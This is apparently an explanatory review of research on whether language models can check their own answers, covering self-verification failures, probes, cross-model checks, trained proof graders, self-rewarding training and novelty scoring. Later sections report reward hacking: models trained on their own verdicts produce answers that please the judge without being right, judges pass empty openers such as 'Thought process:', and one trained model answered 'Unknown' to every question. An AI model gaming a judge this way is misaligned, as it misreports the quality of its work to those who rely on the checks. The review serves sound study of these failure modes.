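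The models favoured their own right answers too. The preference was on average 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but this difference varied widely between models, and two of the six favoured their wrong answers slightly less than their right ones.

Jin and colleagues tested two likely explanations. One is that the models barely use the image when they check an answer. When the researchers replaced the image with the most similar other image, 66.4 percent of the wrongly accepted answers still passed, as did 70.4 percent of the rightly accepted ones. The image influenced the verdict somewhat, but it hardly helped separate right answers from wrong ones.

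The other explanation is that seeing the proposed answer biases the model toward it. To test this, the researchers hid the answer and had the model solve the problem again. In 79.0 percent of cases where the original answer was wrong, the new one repeated it or was compatible with it. Only about 8 percent of the new answers were right.

A narrower question worked better. Suppose a model accepts its answer that a lesion is in the left lung, but outputs "right lung" when it solves the problem again. The MirageCheck method uses this disagreement to determine what to look for.

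1. Without seeing the image, the model turns the two answers into a neutral question, such as "On which side is the lesion?"
2. In a new conversation, it sees only the image and this question, and writes down what it observes.
3. It then sees the written observation and the two answers in random order, and picks the answer that fits. If that isn't the original answer, the program withdraws the acceptance.

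MirageCheck accepted 39.5 percent of wrong answers, compared with 58.9 percent for the best existing method. Much of this reduction came from accepting fewer answers overall, since it also accepted about 12 percentage points fewer of the right answers. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, rose from 57.8 to 61.2 percent, where random guessing would score 50. On the hardest dataset, MirageCheck scored 51.8 percent, slightly less than the existing method.

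The models also kept accepting errors when they used their own verdicts to revise their answers. In each of five rounds, a model judged its answer, then revised it using the verdict and explanation. Depending on the dataset, 67 to 96 percent of the initially wrong answers were still wrong at the end and approved by the model. Only 1.5 to 5.9 percent became right. Average accuracy fell from 41.2 to 38.6 percent. With MirageCheck in the loop, it stayed at 41.3 percent, so better checking prevented the decline but didn't make the models more accurate.

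### How much is an acceptance worth?

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 60 percent right. It then checks its answers and accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 71 percent of the wrong ones. That leaves 540 right answers and 284 wrong ones, so 65.5 percent of the accepted answers are right. A user who trusts only accepted answers gains 5.5 percentage points in accuracy but loses 176 answers, 60 of which were right.

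The calculation is simpler with odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one:

odds after acceptance = odds before × (share of right answers accepted / share of wrong answers accepted)

The odds that an answer is right are 1.5 before the check and 1.5 × (0.90 / 0.71) = 1.9 if the answer passes it. Accepting more of the right answers can't help much, because even if the model accepted all of them, only 67.9 percent of accepted answers would be right. Rejecting more of the wrong ones would help much more. For 95 percent of accepted answers to be right, the model would have to accept only about 7 percent of its wrong answers, down from 71 percent.

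### Do larger models do better?

The 71 percent rate probably doesn't carry over to other models and tasks. Even among small vision-language models, Jin and colleagues found that false acceptance was 22 to 34 percentage points lower on ordinary pictures than on medical ones. The models also struggled with very basic questions, such as whether a marked region lay in the left or right half of a scan, or in the top or bottom half. Even when given the coordinate that settled the question, they gave a correct verdict only 57 percent of the time. A larger model would very likely do much better at that.

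*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues at Meta, 2026) tested eight text models with 3 to 120 billion parameters on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. None of the models had been trained specifically to check their own answers. They accepted 31.7 percent of their wrong answers, less than half the medical models' rate, but also rejected 33.1 percent of their right ones.

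Those unnecessary rejections reduced accuracy when the models tried to correct themselves. Self-correction spoiled 10.9 percent of the answers that were right at first and fixed 6.2 percent of those that were wrong. A model that starts with 60 percent right would lose 6.5 percentage points and gain 2.5. A more lenient checker misses many errors, but its rejections are more trustworthy. Gemma 3 rarely rejected a right answer, and a second attempt raised its accuracy on trivia from 75.5 to 79.2 percent.

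The main difficulty for the models in the Meta study was deciding whether an answer was wrong. Once the researchers told them it was, they were much better at correcting it. If they had written their reasoning as separate steps, they could often find the first faulty step and continue correctly from the step before it, which raised accuracy by 20 to 40 percent.

*RefusalBench*, by Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), provides some data on own-work bias in larger commercial models. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, rewrote answerable questions to make them unanswerable from the text provided, then graded their own and one another's rewrites. On one of two benchmarks, the models passed 91.0 percent of their own rewrites and 82.1 percent of the others'. Claude 4 Sonnet was stricter with its own, passing 75.7 percent of them and 97.3 percent of the others'. The models disagreed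 so much about quality that the researchers kept only the rewrites that every model had passed. Because this task had no answer key, the figures show leniency toward one's own work but not how often a model accepts its own errors.

To compare the tests, the table applies each one's acceptance rates to the same baseline, a model that gets 60 percent of its answers right. For the medical models, the share of right answers accepted is calculated from their balanced accuracy.

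| Test | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six medical vision-language models, own answers | about 83% | 71% | about 64% |
| Gemma 3 27B on trivia, own answers | 98% | 68% | 68% |
| Eight models at Meta, own answers | 67% | 32% | 76% |
| GPT 5.4 on basketball scores, other people's answers | 80% | 12% | 91% |

GPT 5.4 scores best, but it is also the only model in the table that didn't have to judge its own errors, so it is unclear how much of its lead comes from being a better model. Given the *RefusalBench* results, some frontier models probably also prefer their own wrong answers. The size of this preference has to be measured for each model, and in Claude 4 Sonnet it is reversed.

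### Agreement among samples

Agreement among repeated samples needs no verdict. Self-consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer, and semantic entropy measures how widely the samples scatter over different meanings:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of samples with each meaning. If ten samples split five, three and two, the entropy is 1.03. If all ten agree, it is zero. This can reveal errors because a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so a model that is guessing tends to scatter.

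Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, measured semantic entropy with ten samples from small open models. The AUROC was 0.80 on trivia and 0.73 on math word problems, but only 0.61 on multiple-choice exam questions.

Agreement between samples doesn't reveal errors that a model makes consistently. If a model has wrongly learned that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923, all ten samples may give that year, and the entropy is then zero, as it would be for ten correct answers. The medical models are an extreme example, since they repeated most of their errors even when they couldn't see their earlier answers.

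Having a model judge the same answer repeatedly runs into the same problem. Samanta and colleagues had models judge each answer nine times and took the majority verdict. This raised the share of wrong answers detected from 68 to only 70 percent, whereas nine independent verdicts would have raised it to about 88 percent. When one negative verdict was enough to reject an answer, the models detected 95 percent of the wrong answers but kept only 31 percent of the right ones. When all nine verdicts had to be negative, these proportions were roughly reversed.

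*Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) found that agreement among sampled answers performed roughly at chance, with an AUROC between 0.43 and 0.54 on four benchmarks. The choice of benchmarks may explain this. At least one, HaluEval, supplies a ready-made right answer and wrong answer to each question. Sampling measures how unsure a model is about the question, so it gives both answers nearly the same score.

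### Reading the activations

Probes, which are classifiers that read a model's activations, did much better in the same study. Their AUROC was 0.90 to 0.93 on a test about common misconceptions and at least 0.997 on HaluEval.

A score of 0.997 is suspiciously high. *PARALLAX* (2026), which tries to separate real error detection from benchmark quirks, warns that superficial clues are common in popular benchmarks. For example, if the ready-made wrong answers are longer than the right ones or differ in style, a probe can learn to detect length or style. It would then fail on errors that a model wrote itself in its usual style.

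Probes may also not reveal anything that only the model itself could know. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained probes on the activations of a second model that only read the text, and used them to detect statements that the source documents didn't support. The AUROC was 0.89, or 0.86 when averaged over the separate tasks. So some errors can be detected without access to the model that wrote the text. The evidence comes mostly from one benchmark, and the study didn't test a probe on the activations of the model that wrote the text, which might have done better. But when Kadavath and colleagues trained two similar models to predict which questions they could answer, each was somewhat better at predicting its own success than the other's.

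Kumaran and colleagues applied a probe to Gemma 3's internal activations at the line break right after its answer, before the model reads the request to check it. The probe predicted the model's later verdict with an AUROC of 0.99. Among wrong answers alone, where the answer's original probability did not help predict the verdict, the probe still scored 0.96. They conclude that the model evaluates its answer in a way that is partly independent of how it produced the answer. This is good evidence that a generative model can have its own evaluator.

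But the probe predicted the model's verdict on its answer, not whether the answer was right, and the model approved 68 percent of its wrong answers. The model's stated confidence scored 0.74 at predicting whether an answer was right, and the probability of the answer scored 0.76. The extra evaluation therefore explains the model's verdicts much better than it predicts whether its answers are right. The activations did contain a little information that the model's outputs lacked. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the activations predicted whether the new one would be right with an AUROC of 0.61, while stated confidence and probabilities did no better than chance.

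A probe doesn't solve the problem of consistent errors either, because it relies on differences between the model's activations for right and wrong answers. If the model stores a false date from training the same way it stores true ones, the probe may have nothing to detect.

### Facts that a model holds but doesn't give

A model sometimes gives a wrong answer even though the right one is among its most probable answers. *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?* (2024) tested Llama 3 8B on facts from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. It reports that the model's most probable answer was right 17.2 percent of the time, but the right answer was among its five most probable 57.9 percent of the time.

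The right answer therefore ranked second to fifth for about 41 percent of the facts, but this doesn't show that the model could have picked it out. Someone who can only narrow the capital of Kazakhstan down to five cities knows something about the question but not the answer.

*Inside-Out* (2025) comes closer to testing whether a model can pick the right answer. It measures knowledge by how often a score ranks a right answer above a wrong one, and it calls knowledge hidden if a score computed from the model's activations does this better than any score based on its outputs. Across three language models, the activation score had an average relative advantage of 40 percent. For example, if the best output-based score ranked 50 percent of the pairs correctly, the activation score would rank about 70 percent correctly.

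A model can contain information about which of its answers are right that doesn't appear in the answers or in its judgments of them, but a researcher has to extract it.

### Asking a different model

If a model tends to approve its own errors, a different model could judge its answers instead. In an example from Gorbett and Jana, Llama 3 8B confidently answered that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, but the right year is 1941. When Qwen 2.5 7B read the answer, it gave "1942" a low probability, which signalled a possible error.

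They turned this into a score called cross-model perplexity. The second model reads the question and the answer without generating any text, and the score is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives to the answer's tokens. A high score means the answer is unlikely under the second model. They also measured how uncertain the second model was at each token, regardless of which token the first model had written there, and compared both scores with slower methods. The table gives the average AUROC over pairs of models in which the second was clearly more accurate.

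| Signal | Exam questions | Trivia with a source text | Trivia without one | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's verdict when asked | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.60 |
| Second model's surprise at the answer | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Second model's uncertainty | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Whether the second model gives the same answer | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Agreement among ten samples from the first model | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.73 |

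Asking the second model for a verdict did little better than guessing, although its probabilities contained useful information. Yeom and colleagues got better results by asking models about their own answers, so the outcome probably depends a lot on the prompt and the models. The score of 0.90 for word problems also needs some caution. One of the second models solved 90 percent of these problems, while the models it checked solved as few as 24 percent, so comparing their answers with its own was almost the same as looking them up.

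On exam questions, the second model didn't have to be better than the first. Some of the highest scores came from pairs of similarly sized models from different developers, which suggests that differences in training were what mattered. On trivia, a stronger second model helped, presumably because it has to know the fact the first one got wrong.

Disagreement between two models fails to identify wrong answers when both make the same mistakes. Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B were about equally accurate on trivia, but the second model's surprise at the first model's answers had an AUROC of 0.42, worse than guessing. The first model's own uncertainty had an AUROC of 0.85.

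Frontier models share errors as well. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 both answered more than 90 percent of the questions about share prices correctly, but failed on the same questions more than twice as often as chance would predict. Suppose each model gets 8 percent wrong. If their errors were independent, the second model would fail on 8 percent of the questions the first got wrong. At twice that rate, it would fail on 16 percent and still answer most of them correctly. Shared errors are probably more common on questions where the public record is thin or mistaken, because both models learned from much the same text.

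## Can training give a model a judgment it can use on itself?

Developers had trained most of the models in these tests to give answers rather than check them, and learning to solve problems doesn't reliably teach a model to check solutions. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, rewarded a small Qwen model for solving mathematics problems and then had it judge another model's solutions. It judged 46 percent of them correctly, the same as before the training. Several groups have therefore started to train models to check answers. This requires verdicts to train on, which can come from an answer key, expert graders or the model itself.

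### Learning from an answer key

Chen and colleagues trained models on verdicts about their own solutions. Each round has four steps.

1. The model writes eight solutions to each problem in a batch.
2. A program compares the final answers with an answer key and labels each solution right or wrong.
3. The program discards garbled solutions and any problem on which every attempt failed. From the rest, it picks equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, spread over many problems.
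4. The model reads a problem with one of its solutions and judges whether the solution is correct. It earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

The data contain equal numbers of examples to approve and reject, so a model can't do well by approving everything. They also include the model's own mistakes, labelled as mistakes, as did the data used to train AlphaFold's confidence score. Labelled errors also make detection possible in Gold's game.

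For comparison, the researchers trained copies of the same models with the usual reward for right answers. The table shows accuracy in percent, first at solving problems from six mathematics benchmarks and then at judging another model's solutions.

| Qwen2.5 model | Solving, after training to solve | Solving, after training to judge | Judging, before training | Judging, after training to solve | Judging, after training to judge |
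|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3 billion | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7 billion | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

Models trained only to judge were about as good at solving problems as models trained to solve them. They also wrote much less. The largest averaged 1,152 tokens per problem, compared with 4,458 after training to solve. Chen and colleagues think these models got better at noticing when their reasoning went wrong, and so wasted fewer words on checks that changed nothing.

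But the advantage in judging shrinks from 16 points for the smallest model to less than one for the largest. The experiment included no model above 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether any advantage would remain in a much larger one.

The trained judgment was also somewhat useful to the model itself. The researchers sampled many answers to each problem from the smallest model, took a vote, and let the model's verdicts on its answers influence the result. Once the model had been trained to judge, its verdicts raised accuracy from 55.2 to 56.4 percent on MATH500 and from 25.8 to 27.2 percent on olympiad problems. Without that training, they mostly made no difference or lowered accuracy.

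### Training a proof writer and a proof grader together

Checking final answers against a key doesn't work for proofs, and it can miss faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a grader for proofs written in ordinary mathematical language. Experts scored a sample of model-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (sound, with minor gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The grader learned to predict these scores, with a reward of 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the expert's.

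This reward has a loophole, because a grader that gives a bad proof 0 earns full marks even if it invents the error it reports. Experts therefore scored the gradings too, and a second model, the meta-verifier, was trained on their scores to check whether reported errors exist. When the reward included the meta-verifier's score, the average score the meta-verifier gave the gradings rose from 0.85 to 0.96. The grader's scores for the proofs were no more accurate than before, so the gain was in its explanations.

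The grader's scores then served as the reward for a proof writer. At first, when asked to assess its own proof, the writer tended to call it correct even if the grader easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues had it follow each proof with a self-assessment, and rewarded both parts:

reward = 0.76 × (proof's score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-assigned score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

A fatally flawed proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the model scores it 0 and identifies the real flaw, but no reward if the model scores it 1. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment receives a reward of 1. The model therefore has an incentive to admit errors, but a much stronger incentive to fix them.

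As the writer improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the grader needed new examples. Shao and colleagues had the grader examine each new proof many times and had the meta-verifier check every reported flaw. If no reported flaw held up, the proof got a 1. If enough gradings agreed on a low score and the flaws they reported held up, the proof got that score. Unclear cases were discarded or sent to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced the experts entirely, and spot checks found that its labels matched expert opinion well.

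For each competition problem, the finished model wrote 64 proofs, graded each one 64 times, and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Human experts then marked the results. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Its proofs of the problems it fully solved had passed all 64 of its own gradings, and it usually pointed out a real gap in its proofs of the others. This is strong evidence that training can give a model a usable judgment of its own work, at least in competition mathematics.

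In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) built on this design with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. They dropped the reward for self-assessment and had two specialised versions of the model grade each proof, accepting it only if all 16 grades were perfect. The system scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 IMO, where gold required 29.

They also audited the graders on 300 proofs, using three models from other developers to decide which proofs were correct.

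| Grader | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Version trained on written proofs and gradings | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Panel used in the competition | 1.1% | 81.3% |

The trained version accepted far fewer wrong proofs than the original model, mostly because it was stricter. These rates give a d′, which measures how well a judge tells right from wrong, of about 1.2 for both versions. The estimate is rough because the sample was small and the researchers chose it partly by the panel's own scores. Strictness was still useful here because accepting a wrong proof ended the search, while rejecting a right one only delayed it.

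One proof passed every grading even though a counterexample refuted its conclusion. In the competition itself, the system's own graders and the three outside models both gave the system's work about 32 points. Both groups overrated the same two proofs, so even graders from different developers made the same mistakes.

### Using the model's own verdict as the reward

Expert labels are expensive, so letting a model supply all the verdicts is attractive. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried this with Llama 2 70B. They first trained it on 3,200 human-written replies and 1,630 examples of scoring that agreed with human rankings. The model then repeated the following loop.

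1. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, writes new requests modelled on examples, and the model being trained writes four replies to each.
2. The model being trained also scores each reply out of 5, three times, and a program averages the scores.
3. The program pairs the highest-scoring reply with the lowest, and training makes the winner more probable and the loser less so.
4. The updated model writes and scores the next set of replies.

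Over two passes, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 9.9 to 20.4 percent, as judged by GPT-4. Its agreement with human rankings rose from 78.7 to 81.7 percent without new examples of judging. This gain was much smaller than the earlier one from the human-derived scoring examples, which had raised agreement from 65.1 to 78.7 percent. The average reply also grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters, which may account for some of the wins, since judges tend to favour long replies. Mathematics and logical reasoning improved little. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model use the knowledge it already has.

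Later work found that the judge doesn't always improve. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the training for four rounds with a control on length, and measured the judge's agreement with humans at 63.0 percent in the first round and 61.5 percent in the last. To address this, the paper has the model also judge its own judgments and trains it on those verdicts. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that if the judge stops improving while the model continues to improve, the model learns to exploit the judge's feedback.

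### Rewarding honest confidence

If a right answer scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know". Training on this reward therefore favours guessing, and training a model to report its confidence honestly requires a separate reward.

One approach trains models to predict their own behaviour. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models questions such as how likely they were to answer a question correctly, or whether a change to the prompt would change their answer, and then ran the models to check. In one test, they added a short misleading statement to a word problem. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that their answer would stay the same, but it changed from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

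A predicted rate is scored as one minus the squared error. Claude Opus 4.7 predicted a 92 percent chance that its code would use certain built-in functions, but only one of its five samples did, so it scored 1 − (0.92 − 0.20)² = 0.48. Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a fixed guess from the model's score, as Davidson and colleagues did.

Reward training made three families of open models better at predicting their own behavior, and some of the gain carried over to kinds of questions not used in training. The researchers don't think better predictions reliably show introspection, since a model could also learn how language models generally behave. An accurate prediction is still useful to someone deciding whether to trust an answer.

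A model can more easily earn other confidence rewards without being accurate. *KnowRL* (2025) has a model judge several times whether it can do a task, and rewards it for the share of its verdicts that match the majority. A model that called every task feasible would earn the full reward. Training can also make a model too cautious. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model rewarded for correct outcomes ended up answering "Unknown" to every question in one of two deduction tasks.

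### How much can a model gain from its own verdicts?

When the same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts, and no new data come in, the verdicts can't add facts that the weights lack. They can only change which of its possible answers the model gives. This can still help, because checking an answer may be easier than finding it. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) calls this sharpening. Training the model on its own choices lets it directly give answers it would otherwise have to search for. Power sampling attempts sharpening without training.

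The gain then depends on how much better the model is at checking answers than at producing them. Suppose a model gets each problem right 30 percent of the time. It samples several answers, checks each one, and returns a random answer from those it accepted, or from all of them if it accepted none. If the attempts and verdicts are independent, its accuracy is as follows.

| The model's checking | One answer | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
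|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones | 30% | 45% | 46% |
| Accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones | 30% | 69% | 88% |

With the checking in the middle row, even a thousand samples would give only 46 percent accuracy, because only 46 percent of the accepted answers are right. Training could teach the model to reach 46 percent on its first attempt. A second round would then add less if the model's verdicts are consistent, because it would accept most of its remaining errors.

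The table also assumes the same chance of success on every problem. If a model always solves three problems in ten and never solves the other seven, even perfect checking adds nothing.

*Mind the Gap* (2024) points out that a model that is already right 99 percent of the time can gain at most one percentage point, and its few remaining errors are probably subtle. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) proves that no method can reliably improve a model in a single round of self-reward if the model is so unsure that it spreads its probability thinly over many answers.

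A real best-of-16 test came out close to the table's first row. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judged them itself. The programs it picked passed hidden tests 29 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for a single attempt. The gap between the model's approval rate and the true pass rate grew from 20 to 59 percentage points.

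### Answers that please the judge

Training a model on its own verdicts can raise its approval rate without making it more accurate. Zhou had a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answer school word problems in a format that left little room for reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20 percent. The same model judged the answers without a key, and training rewarded the ones it accepted. Its approval rate rose from 72 to 94 percent, while accuracy stayed about the same. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, approval hardly changed and accuracy rose by three points, so training on the model's verdicts had caused the rise in approval.

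The new wrong answers also fooled other models. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters accepted 77 percent of them, up from 57 percent before the training. Requiring approval from three models by different developers still let 55 percent through.

Zhou's remedy is to make the judge write down its own answer before it compares. The judge accepted 71.9 percent of wrong answers when it was only told to recompute the answer, but 1.2 percent when it had to write its own answer first. This worked because the judge had room to reason and could solve 93 percent of the problems, a much higher accuracy than that of the answers it was judging. On the programming task, the remedy made the smallest judge slightly worse, since its own solutions were mostly wrong. It would probably not have helped the medical models either, since they repeated most of their errors when they solved a problem again. Using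 the remedy as the training reward prevented the inflation but left accuracy about the same.

The damage also depends on how often the model is wrong, because the gap between approval and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When the model could reason and got 84 percent right, the gap after training was only about 9 points. Self-reward is therefore riskiest on the tasks where a model most needs to improve.

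Rubrics have similar problems. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions. A judge model marked the answers, and three stronger models that played no part in the training checked its marks. When GPT-4o-mini was the judge, the share of newly earned marks that all three rejected rose from 39 to 65 percent in medicine and from 63 to 75 percent in science. Typically, the judge had accepted an answer that met only part of a requirement or just mentioned the right topic.

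With a stronger judge, this share stayed between 15 and 28 percent and did not trend upward. Even then, judges who saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's answers. Training had made the answers more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but also less accurate and less concise, which the rubrics largely did not penalize.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a more obvious side effect of training against a judge, in a model built for Indian languages. The training improved the model's scores on several tests, but when the task called for English, the share of replies in the right script fell from 98.6 to 24.5 percent, and the model often copied the source text instead. A separate reward for short reasoning cut the average reasoning length from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score went up. As a fix, the paper suggests penalising length only outside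 a permitted range.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) aims to find a judge's flaws before training. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) adds an opponent, with one model proposing a solution and another criticising it. A judge then votes eight times, and each side's reward is its share of the votes.

### Judges that accept empty answers

A judge can fail even when it is given the correct answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of faulty graders, reports that 94 percent of the outputs became "Thought Process:". It also lists a run in which the model found a judge's weakness by itself. Training collapsed in five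 of its ten repetitions, and 88 percent of the wrongly accepted answers were empty.

Zhao and colleagues then gave judges replies with no content. On one set of questions from many subjects, Llama 3 70B passed the reply "Thought process:" 73 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 67 percent, GPT-4o 29 percent and Claude 4 only 0.5 percent. Neither having judges reason first nor taking a majority vote reliably prevented this.

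More training data worked better. The researchers labelled 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary grading examples. Judges trained on the mixture accepted almost none of the empty replies, although none of the test phrases had appeared in the added data. The exceptions were small, such as a lone comma that one judge accepted 5.1 percent of the time on one benchmark. The judges still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers.

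### Training round after round

Errors in self-reward can build up, because each update changes the judge as well as the answers. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang et al., 2026) measured this in Llama 3.1 8B on safety questions, with GPT-5 as the reference. At the start, 84.8 percent of the model's verdicts on its own answers matched GPT-5's. Three rounds of self-reward raised the quality of its answers from 89.9 to 92.2 percent.

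The researchers then reversed some of the correct verdicts. When about 81 percent of verdicts were still correct, quality barely changed. At 72 percent, it fell by 13.3 points over three rounds, and at 17 percent it fell to 11.6 percent. Self-reward became harmful at a different level for a smaller Llama model, so no single threshold applies to all models.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with a fixed judge to separate the harm done by bad verdicts from the harm done by the loop. At 72 percent agreement, the first update was the same in both versions. Over the next two rounds, quality fell by another 12.8 points when the judge changed along with the model, but by only 0.1 points when the judge stayed fixed. Their remedy removes from each update the weight changes that would most affect the model's verdicts. This made training more robust to corrupted verdicts while keeping the benefits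 of good ones.

Repeated self-training can also fail to improve a model. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) describes systems that had to continue data produced by a hidden rule. Repeated training on a system's own output left accuracy at 0.538, about where it started. A system that proposed rules and had an independent check test them reached 0.990. That system also differed in searching for explicit rules, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

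### Does a trained judgment carry over to other tasks?

Trained judgment carries over most clearly to new work of the same kind. The models that Chen and colleagues trained on their own solutions also became better at judging another model's solutions, but all the solutions were in mathematics. The judges that learned to reject opening sentences also rejected lone punctuation marks, and did so on datasets they weren't trained on.

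Labels from a program that checks formal proofs can also improve a model's judgment of proofs written in ordinary language. *LeanPRM* (2026) used one such program, Lean, to label every step of 10,634 ordinary-language proofs. Models trained on these labels beat models trained on human labels on four of five benchmarks, and they could judge a proof without Lean. But the two sets of labels covered different problems, so the proofs themselves may explain part of the gain. All the faulty steps also came from one model, Claude, and may not include the errors that other models make.

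Harder problems are a more demanding test, even within one subject. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. On mathematics problems that the trained model mostly failed, the judge's average estimate was 28 percent, but only 17 percent of the answers were correct. The paper proposes adjusting the estimates using about a hundred answers to hard problems that someone has already checked.

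There is much less evidence that judgment transfers between subjects. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, self-reward on general requests did little to improve mathematics. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) lists as an unsolved problem that self-improvement on one task helps only with similar tasks. None of these experiments tested whether, for example, training a model to find gaps in olympiad proofs makes it better at spotting flaws in legal arguments, though it may well do so.

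Judging whether an idea is new or worth pursuing is even less like these training tasks, and it has no answer key. Researchers have instead used journals' decisions and experimental results as labels.

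## Can a model tell whether its own idea is new and worth pursuing?

Whether an idea is new depends on what it is compared with, while the correctness of a mathematical answer does not. An idea can be new in the sense that the model seldom produces it, that nobody has published it, or that experts who know the literature would not have thought of it.

### What a model's probabilities can show

An idea can be absent from the literature, surprising to experts, or improbable under a model, and it often has only some of these properties. In the early 1980s, when most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that a bacterium causes most of them. The idea surprised experts, but a language model trained today gives it a high probability because textbooks repeat it. The same model may give a tiny probability to a treatment that is in the literature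 but was described only in a single thesis fifty years ago. It will also readily suggest testing a drug at 15 milligrams when the published trials used 10 and 20. Perhaps nobody has run that trial, but the suggestion would not surprise experts.

A model's probabilities can indicate only how rare an idea is for that model. If one idea appears 60 times in 200 sampled replies and another appears once, the second is unusual for that model at that temperature. Raising the temperature would probably make it less unusual, even though the published literature would be the same. The model also assigns probabilities to particular wordings, so a familiar idea in odd words gets a low probability. Checking whether an idea is absent from the literature requires a search that includes work published after the model's training ended, and judging whether it would surprise experts requires knowing what they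 expect.

Whether an idea is absent from the literature also depends on what counts as a new idea. Schopf and Färber (2026), in *Is this Idea Novel?*, collect several definitions. One requires a new element of knowledge, another is based on how far a contribution departs from existing work, and a third also includes new combinations of familiar parts.

A model has still been trained on a great deal of literature, so its answer when asked to judge an idea might be more informative than its probabilities. Researchers usually test this by comparing the model's judgments with those of human reviewers, whose labels mix some knowledge of the literature with some sense of what is surprising.

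### Scoring ideas from 1 to 5

Schopf and Färber built a benchmark, RINoBench, from papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, in 2022 and 2023. About three reviewers had scored each paper for novelty. They dropped papers whose scores differed by more than one point, averaged the scores for each remaining paper, and converted the averages to a scale from 1 ("not novel") to 5 ("highly innovative and novel"). After further checks, 1,381 ideas remained. A model reads a summary of each idea with about 25 related titles and abstracts, then scores the idea's novelty and explains the score.

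The main measure is macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 values for the five scores a model could give an idea. For each score, F1 combines the share of ideas given that score that deserved it with the share of ideas deserving it that received it. A perfect macro-F1 is 100, and the best model, GPT-5, reached 17.2. None of the seven models correctly identified any of the ideas that reviewers had judged not novel.

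Every model did worse than choosing scores at random, which would give a macro-F1 of about 18.5 on this test set. Of the 277 ideas, 15 have a score of 1, 60 a 2, 87 a 3, 81 a 4 and 34 a 5.

The models' scores were on average only about one point from the reviewers', which Schopf and Färber find somewhat reassuring, but this doesn't show that the models can tell new ideas from old ones. GPT-5's average error was 0.93, while a judge that gave every idea a 3 would have an average error of 0.86.

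The models' written reasons were much better than their scores. GPT-4.1 matched most of the reviewers' arguments to arguments in the models' reasons. However, the models wrote more arguments than the reviewers, which makes it easier to cover the reviewers' points.

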